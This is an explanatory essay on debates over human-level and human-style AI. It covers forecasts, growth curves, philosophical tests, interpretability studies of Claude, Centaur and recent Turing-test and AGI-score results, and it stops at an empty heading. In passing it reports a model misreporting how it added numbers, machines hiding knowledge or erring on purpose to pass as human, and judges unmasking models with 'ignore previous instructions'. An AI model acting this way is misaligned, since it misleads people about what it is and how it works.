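# Human-style intelligence and the pace of AI progress

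## What is the dispute about?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to build machines that can do what human minds do. They have never agreed on how soon that will happen, or on how much anyone must first learn about the mind. In October 2011, *MIT Technology Review* published two short articles that covered most of the disagreement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and he regarded brain research as a main route to them. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves thought this was far too soon. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that scientific understanding of cognition does not grow exponentially, and that the software for such machines cannot be built before that understanding exists. (The "singularity" is technological change so fast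 that it breaks with human history; Kurzweil expects it by 2045.) A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001.

In their exchange, Kurzweil and Allen each answered three separate questions together. What must a machine share with people before it counts as having human intelligence? Can anyone build such a machine without understanding human thought? Does progress speed up, level off or come in jumps? An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, someone can believe that the mind gets harder to understand with every decade of research and still expect human-level machines soon, if they think engineers don't need to understand it. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly divided the case for superhuman AI into five assumptions on his site, The Technium. They include that AI is getting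 smarter at an exponential rate, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, and that silicon can carry human intelligence. He thought none of the five had evidence behind it when he wrote, but a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

### What a machine must share with people

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the essay that Allen and Greaves cited, defines human-level capability broadly, to include musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world, and responding appropriately to emotion. *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes it more briefly as matching the "range and subtlety of human intelligence". Both versions describe human-level intelligence, meaning performance that equals people's on some stated range of tasks, however the machine produces it. Human-style intelligence is intelligence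 that resembles people's in how it works or learns, a looser idea with no fixed meaning in the literature. Kurzweil expected his machines to have a good deal of both, and he treated consciousness as a further question that passing for human would not settle.

Other people define human-level intelligence differently, and their predicted dates vary with the definition. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum's editors asked technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil repeated his prediction of 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus guessed 20 to 50 years for the narrower goal of reading, comprehending and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rewrote the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that they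 were well over 100 years away.

Brooks's and Kurzweil's forecasts look about a century apart, but part of that gap comes from how the forecasts were rewritten. If a machine in 2029 equalled people at every task but had no experiences, Kurzweil's forecast would have come true without contradicting Brooks's. It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much of the remaining gap is a disagreement about the machines themselves.

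### Whether building one requires understanding thought

Allen and Greaves base their case on software, arguing that faster computers are of little use until somebody knows what program to run on them, and that nobody can write that program without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They add that what they call a "complexity brake" slows progress toward this understanding, because each further step in understanding a natural system tends to require more specialised knowledge than the last.

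*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, lays this argument out premise by premise. There are three ways to get the software: work out in detail how the brain functions, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves are right only if none of the three succeeds before 2045. They could be right about the pace of neuroscience and still be wrong about the date if either of the other two methods worked by then.

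The question of copying the brain drew the quickest reply. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology already lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so a sufficiently good copy of a brain might work without anyone knowing why. Allen and Greaves had an answer in their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked up the same week. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight, because one also has to know how the parts behave. Kurzweil had conceded a version of this point ten years earlier, when he wrote that researchers must understand a brain's local processes to copy it, though not necessarily all of the higher-level ones. The remaining disagreement about copying is therefore fairly narrow, and concerns how much one must know about neurons and their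 connections and how quickly anyone can learn it. It may not involve a theory of reasoning or language.

Kurzweil thought engineers were more likely to draw insights from brain research than to copy the brain. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply published by Edge, he said that they would combine insights from hundreds of brain regions, and that this need not mean modelling each neuron. The 2001 essay also mentions a route that relies little on brain research: evolve and train large neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units, which adjust the connections as they learn) until they can read documents and model the knowledge in them. He still called reverse engineering the "most compelling scenario". It was therefore fair for Allen and Greaves to criticize that route, which Kurzweil ranked highest, but it was never his only one. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the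 singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* made this objection, saying that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite.

Someone can doubt that understanding is necessary and still expect progress to be slow. The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that computers as capable as brains would arrive within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. Even that is slower than Kurzweil predicts. Without emulation, Hanson expected such computers to take two to four centuries.

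The idea that understanding comes first is as old as the field. In August 1955 four researchers asked for support for a summer study at Dartmouth College, which Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes as the birth of AI research. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. This plan requires describing intelligence before programming it. Like Allen and Greaves 56 years later, the researchers thought software was the bottleneck. They wrote that existing computers might lack the speed and memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what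 we have". They were much more optimistic than Allen and Greaves about removing that obstacle, and thought ten people working for two months might make a significant advance on at least one of the problems.

The conjecture says only that a precise description of a feature of intelligence is enough to build a machine that simulates it. It doesn't imply the converse, which Allen and Greaves need, that no such machine will be built without a deep understanding. The proposal's list of topics also leaves room for another approach. Under "Neuron Nets", McCarthy and colleagues asked how a set of hypothetical neurons might be arranged to form concepts. If a network can form a concept for itself, its builders may never need to write down what the concept consists of.

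### What shape progress takes

"Exponential" often serves as a loose word for "fast". It has an exact meaning, and the argument turns on it. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in each equal period. The factor need not be large: a sum that gains 2 percent every year grows exponentially too. The usual way to express the speed is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. If something starts at x₀ and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it stands at

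x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T).

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil described the project to sequence the human genome. When it had finished 1 percent of its work, he reasoned that it was nearly done, because output was doubling every year and seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, would take it past 100 percent. By his account, the project finished seven years later. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that computing gets roughly ten times cheaper every five years, which means that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every eighteen months.

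People usually check for exponential growth on a logarithmic plot, where equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. By Kurzweil's figures, the early internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside it noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everybody noticed. The earlier rise is invisible beside the later one on an ordinary plot, but the two have the same slope on a logarithmic plot because the network quadrupled in two years both times.

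A line that curves upward on a logarithmic plot means that the doubling time is shrinking. Kurzweil reported this for the computing speed that $1,000 buys, which in his data doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every year by 2001. A line that bends downward means that the growth factor is falling, not necessarily that growth is about to stop. A quantity that gains ten units every year bends downward on this kind of plot even if it never stops growing.

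Logistic growth follows an S-curve. It starts out almost exactly like exponential growth, slows after an inflection point halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. For example, rabbits in a new habitat multiply freely until food and space run short. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached.

An exponential curve that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 2^t after t periods. A logistic curve with the same starting value, the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 1,000 · 2^t / (999 + 2^t).

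| Periods | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Logistic falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 97% |

For the first five periods, ordinary measurements could not distinguish the two curves. The shortfall in the last column is very nearly the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has already reached. At period 8, the logistic curve is at about 20 percent of its ceiling and about 20 percent below the exponential. An observer whose measurements have a 10 percent error would therefore not detect the slowdown until growth had reached roughly a tenth of the ceiling. The observer also usually does not know where the ceiling is. If it were one million instead of 1,000, the logistic curve would be at 1,023 after ten periods, compared with 1,024 for the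 exponential. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is thus good evidence that any ceiling is still some way above the data, but it cannot show that there is no ceiling.

Progress can also be stepwise, made mainly by a few separate advances with slower improvement between them. On a logarithmic plot this looks like a staircase if it is measured often enough. For example, a quantity might start at 1 and stay there until it jumps to 8 at period 3, then to 64 at period 6 and 512 at period 9. Someone who measured it only at those periods would record the same numbers as if it had doubled every period.

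These shapes can also nest inside one another, and Kurzweil's position depends on that. He accepts that any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and runs out. But he argues that a new method takes over each time, and that the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential because each advance supplies better tools for the next. Allen and Greaves describe progress as closer to a staircase with steps of unpredictable width. In brain science, they write, slow laboratory work alternates with "unpredictable flashes of insight", and the big conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule. Both sides expect jumps, but they disagree about whether the jumps come often and regularly enough for a forecaster to date them.

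Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contend that prominent debates about the future of AI are primarily philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily disagreements about the technologies. That fits the 2011 exchange rather well. Kurzweil sees the past as one long acceleration from the first cells to the microchip, while Allen and Greaves find no such regularity in the history of original research. It fits less well once somebody names a quantity and a period, because anyone can then check the records to see whether that quantity grew by a constant factor over those years.

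In 2011 the two sides were arguing about different quantities. Kurzweil's best data were on calculations per second per dollar, a measurable quantity with a century of observations. Allen and Greaves were writing about how well science understands cognition, which has no unit of measurement and no comparable record. AI Impacts' main criticism of their article was that, without comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI, a reader cannot conclude anything about a particular year from "slow, with far to go". Kurzweil has the same problem when he moves from hardware to the software of intelligence, where he gave examples but no measured trend.

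## What can "human-style" intelligence mean?

Calling a machine's intelligence "human-style" could mean that it behaves as people do, reaches its results by the same process, learns in the same way, has the same structure, or has the same inner experience. A machine can resemble people in one of these ways and not the others, so the claim that AI is or isn't human-style means little until someone specifies which way.

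### Five kinds of likeness

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explained that a machine's accuracy might give it away, and that its programmers could have it make mistakes on purpose. Matching people's behaviour is therefore a different standard from human-level intelligence, which a machine could reach by answering at once and correctly.

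Behaviour is weak evidence of what produces it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation that could fit into an hour and looks up the right one. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations. But it would win Turing's game without reaching its replies the way people do.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both attended the Dartmouth study in 1956, wanted a machine that solved problems by the same process as people. They had students think aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the steps in the transcripts with those of their General Problem Solver, a program that repeatedly looked for ways to reduce the difference between its current position and its goal. However closely it matched the students on those problems, the program could not hold a conversation, and it had not learned its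 methods, which Newell and Simon had written in.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. He thought psychologists could test for strong equivalence using evidence such as response times. If people take longer over 36 + 59 than over 36 + 52 because the first sum involves a carry, a strongly equivalent program should take more steps on the first sum.

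How much has to match also depends on the level of description. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) separates three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. Two systems can be alike at one level and differ at the level below. A cash register, one of Marr's examples, computes the same thing as a child doing addition. They may even use the same algorithm, starting from the right-hand column and carrying digits, although one runs on transistors and the other on neurons.

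Brenden Lake and colleagues compared machines with people mainly by how they learn. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) argued that people learn quickly because they build causal models of the world, start with an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds, and recombine parts they already know. It compared people with a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games. The network had about 924 hours of play per game, while the professional player had about two. On one game, *Frostbite*, the network still scored less than a tenth as well as the player. Improved versions discussed in the paper narrowed the gap in score but needed just as much practice. A later program, EfficientZero (2021), reached human-level scores on average after about two hours of play per game.

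In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that could learn a new handwritten character from one example, roughly as well as people can, by working out which pen strokes might have produced it. It learned in a fairly human way without having anything like the structure of a brain.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made efficient learning the definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined it as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If one leaves out the weights that his formula gives to different tasks and training histories, it comes down to

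intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are the knowledge built into the system, and generalisation difficulty is how much of the task the practice doesn't cover. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. Chollet's measure gives the first a much higher score. But a program could also score well by learning quickly in a way that people don't. Chollet therefore based his test, a set of grid puzzles called ARC, on the basic knowledge that people have from early childhood.

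Whole brain emulation aims for the same structure as a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the technical requirements, beginning with a detailed brain scan. A working emulation should also match the original in process and learning, but it need not behave like an adult. An emulation of a newborn, for example, would immediately lose Turing's game. If engineers copied the connections but left out the way experience changes them, the emulation might talk for a while but never learn anything.

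In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. To argue against it, he imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. Even if his answers were perfect, he would understand none of them. Some critics replied that a program could simulate every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle then imagined a man operating water pipes connected in the same pattern as that speaker's brain, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Others replied that the whole system understands, even if the man inside it doesn't.

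Searle's argument is about understanding, and people often extend it to subjective experience. Both are separate from ability, because he stipulates that the room answers everything correctly. If he is right, a machine could do everything people do and have no mind, but whether he is right makes no difference to its test scores. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) set experience aside for a related reason, which is that they know of no falsifiable test for it that could guide engineers. The term "strong AI" causes confusion because other writers use it for ability. Goldfeder and colleagues note that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson used it to mean a system that could do the tasks people are paid to do.

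### How a language model adds

Addition shows how easily the same behaviour can come from different processes. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Nobody programs it to do arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released five months before the paper, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

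To add 36 and 59, people learn at school to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku instead follows several paths in parallel, with no sign of a carried 1. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. Another works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

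The researchers also found that the table entry for 6 and 9 is active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the entry helps the model predict the year of publication, which follows from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the entry to compute the year.

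When asked how it had got 95, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this explanation differs from the actual process because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to find its own way of doing arithmetic internally. A teacher who saw only the conversation would conclude that Haiku adds the way a pupil does.

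In Marr's terms, the model and the pupil compute the same function with partly different algorithms on entirely different hardware. The algorithms overlap because many people have also memorised the one-digit sums. Carrying, the schoolbook method, is only one of several human processes. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally may instead add 36 and 60 and subtract 1. People also misreport how they reached a result, so Haiku's mistaken account of its own method may be one of its more human traits. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), compares that account to experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made.

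Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams come from a simplified substitute for the model, so they checked the main steps by intervening in the model itself. The addition result is good evidence that this model has its own method for short sums, but it does not show that language models generally reason in unfamiliar ways. Although addition is a small part of cognition, the result bears on Allen and Greaves's claim that understanding has to come before the software, because Anthropic's training produced a working method for addition that its researchers had to discover afterwards.

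### Predicting people's choices

Centaur is a much broader attempt to make a machine behave like people. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in 2025, further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on records of what people did in psychology experiments. The records, called Psych-101, cover 160 tasks, about 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. The team wrote out each experiment in ordinary language so that the model could read the instructions and predict the participant's choices one at a time.

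"We essentially taught it to mimic the choices", Binz told The New York Times (2025). The team then tested the model on responses it had not seen, and it predicted them better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* repeats this figure without disputing it. When Centaur played some of the games by itself, including one about searching for treasure by spaceship, it developed the same search strategies as the volunteers.

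Centaur reproduced variation between people as well as their average behaviour. In one well-known learning task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, while others work out the task's structure and plan accordingly. Binz and colleagues found that repeated runs of Centaur covered both approaches and mixtures of the two, much as a group of people does. Centaur also failed to predict non-human behaviour, which they took as a good sign because a model that could predict any sequence of choices would not be specific to humans.

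None of this settles how Centaur makes its predictions. Predicting a person's next choice shows at most what Pylyshyn called weak equivalence, and only in a limited set of situations. *Centaur: A model without a theory* contends that Centaur's developers never severely tested it on the effects that help psychologists choose between theories. It adds that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given a slightly changed experiment or absurd instructions, and that it lacks even the most basic mechanical limits of human thought. For example, people can keep only a few items in mind at once. A language model that can look back at everything in its input has no such limit, although it may imitate the resulting errors in situations that resemble its training data.

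*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour indicates some alignment with the mechanisms of human thought, an inference it attributes to Binz's team. Its proposed remedy starts with the training data. A model trained on the choices of thousands of participants in an experiment can predict the next participant's choices from regularities in that data, whatever caused them.

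The Centaur team presents the model partly as a tool for finding theories, which it can be without working as people do. In one experiment, participants chose between products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple candidate theory did not, then revised the theory to cover them. The revised theory fitted the data as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to understand. In the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*, the team says its next step is to find out which computations inside Centaur correspond to which decision processes. The critics' point about process is therefore unanswered for now, but outsiders can investigate it too, because Binz and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, released the model and its training data.

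### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers at Anthropic have since looked for a more general similarity in process. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work mostly in parallel and outside awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a workspace they can all use. People can report that information, keep it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that something similar forms in Claude models during training, although nobody designed it in.

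They started from the model's ability to report. A language model processes each word through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in those numbers affects the final layer, for the same word and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here ℓ is the layer, t and t′ are positions in the text, and E is the average. Applying J_ℓ to the numbers at a given moment, and then applying the model's own table for turning numbers into words, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it does. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the list at successive layers, though neither word was in the sentence.

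These representations never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity at a layer, but they have a large effect on what it reports. In one test, the model picked an item in a category and named it. Swapping the reportable part of the item's representation for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the representation did so in 5 percent. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish.

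The first piece of structural evidence is that this information appears only in a band of middle layers. Its capacity is also limited, since only about six words were present at a time when the model read lists of unrelated words. Later parts of the network amplify it much more strongly than other information, as one would expect if many processes read it. When Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while the middle layers settled sharply on one country or the other. In people, such a sudden, all-or-none change marks entry into awareness.

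Language models also differ greatly from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction for each word. The model can retrieve earlier internal states with almost no loss, while human working memory fades in seconds. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialist modules in the model. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, regard the result as a landmark but add that Claude has no body and forms no lasting memories from a conversation.

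Human brains and language models are alike at Marr's middle level at most, and only in outline. Both seem to make a small part of their information widely available for flexible reasoning. The details of the algorithm may differ, as they do for addition, and the physical structure certainly does. Independent tests will matter because Anthropic studied its own models and invited the outside experts to comment, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains. The method works on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

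The findings don't settle whether Claude experiences anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so for them, similar enough processes would answer the question. Someone who agrees with Searle would reject that inference, however similar the processes were. The model's abilities also don't always depend on the workspace. Suppressing the workspace damaged its performance on maths problems much less when it could write out its steps.

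### Are people a good standard?

All five likenesses take people as the standard, and some researchers think that is a mistake. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has an agreed list of tasks or way of combining the scores. He defines a system's general performance as an average that depends on the tasks:

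G_μ(A; B) = E_τ∼μ[Π(τ, A; B)].

A is the system, B is its budget of time, computing and other resources, Π is its score on a task τ, and μ is how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose a machine scores 1.0 on arithmetic and 0.6 on conversation, and a person scores 0.3 and 0.95. If the two kinds of task come up equally often, the machine averages 0.80 and the person 0.625. If only a tenth of the tasks are arithmetic, the machine averages 0.64 and the person 0.885, even though their scores on each kind of task are the same as before.

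Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they are bad at much else without noticing it. Magnus Carlsen is an outstanding chess player by human standards, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can fill gaps where people have no ability. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's view.

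Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because the first is about a brain with resources that real people lack.

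A more practical reply is that people are the only example of general intelligence anyone has. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues, two groups that have written definitions of AGI. Human abilities are narrow compared with the range of possible problems, but one kind of mind learns languages, repairs engines, raises children and proves theorems. No other known system had that breadth when researchers began trying to build one that did. Superhuman adaptable intelligence also relies on the human example, because its definition starts from what people can do and what matters to them.

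The objections rule out "human-level" as a label on its own, but they are much weaker against a claim that names the tasks, the people and the resources, such as matching trained accountants at preparing a year's tax returns in the same number of hours. Claims about human-style processes need to be similarly specific, because two people may add 36 and 59 in different ways.

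## How is human-level intelligence tested, and how do current systems score?

Researchers have several ways to make claims of human-level intelligence testable. They check whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, compare it with the full range of human mental abilities, measure how well it learns new tasks, or rank it by the share of people it outperforms. Current systems beat people on some of these tests, but a leading 2025 model scored zero on part of another.

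### Conversation

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, set a stricter standard, requiring that interrogators do no better than chance. They kept Turing's three-party format of interrogator, person and machine. This format is harder for the machine than a one-on-one chat because the interrogator can compare its answers directly with the person's. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

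The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave the model the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

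| Machine | Interrogator took it for the human | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 125 |

The person wins every game that the machine loses, so these figures also show how often interrogators picked the person. They chose the real person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27 percent of games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 would still have met Turing's looser standard, since interrogators correctly identified it as the machine in 64 percent of games.

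Five minutes allows only about eight messages, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges still took GPT-5 for the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent, compared with 17 percent for ELIZA.

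It is less clear that the Turing test measures intelligence. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can do almost nothing, yet they did about equally well. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, so a machine does better if it hides what it knows. Bergen told reporters that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which makes it a test of human-style behaviour more than of human-level ability.

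The models in this experiment passed only with a persona that researchers had written, in English, for participants in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test in Finnish and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions from the description that the human players received. They expected it to fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. In 36 completed games, the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Their score subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the number of games, so that guessing gives zero:

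(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03.

With so few games, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about 64 percent of the time and wrong 28 percent. The experiment therefore rules out a near-perfect ability to spot the model, but it could have missed a moderate one.

Finnish judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Asking about memories, feelings and tastes worked somewhat better. The judges' expertise may also matter. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the sport's facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

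### A profile of abilities

In a Turing test, each judge decides what to ask. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies in advance which abilities to test. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Because the definition requires versatility, strength in a few areas is not enough.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some groups of tests are especially closely correlated. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups. The theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as mentally rotating a shape at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to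 individuals now draw on this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each 10 percent of the total to reward breadth. A score of 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten, not the average of a group that took the tests. Many people with degrees might fall short of it.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
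| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, which covers everyday tasks such as recalling the name of someone you met yesterday or the plot of a film you saw last weekend. In retrieving memories, both models got all their points for producing ideas and words quickly, and none for avoiding invented facts. GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-5 scored between 4 and 7.

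GPT-5's total of 57 percent combines very uneven scores. It earned 29 of 30 points (97 percent) on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28 of 70 (40 percent) on the other seven areas. A system that scored 5.7 out of 10 in every area would have the same total, but it would be much worse at mathematics and, unlike GPT-5, could remember some of what happened the day before. The total also depends on how the areas are weighted. If the three strong areas counted for half of it, GPT-5 would score 68 percent with the same abilities.

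An average also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this and compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts. A score could reflect this limit by multiplying the ten results and taking the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero, because at least one of its results is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues don't use such a score, but they warn that a system could reach 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

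GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, with 17 across reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and 10 in vision and hearing. Neither speed nor either kind of long-term memory improved. The paper scores no later models, so these figures describe AI in 2025. The framework specifies tasks but leaves the choice of test material open, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, although two graders might disagree.

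Researchers might disagree most about tools. A model can partly compensate for its lack of lasting memory by rereading a very long record of past work, and for its tendency to invent facts by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that create an illusion of general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that testing such a model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. If human-level intelligence is about results, Krakauer's argument is stronger, and a workaround should count as long as it works. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that long records are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, a claim about results that can be tested on newer systems.

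### Do AI scores have a general factor?

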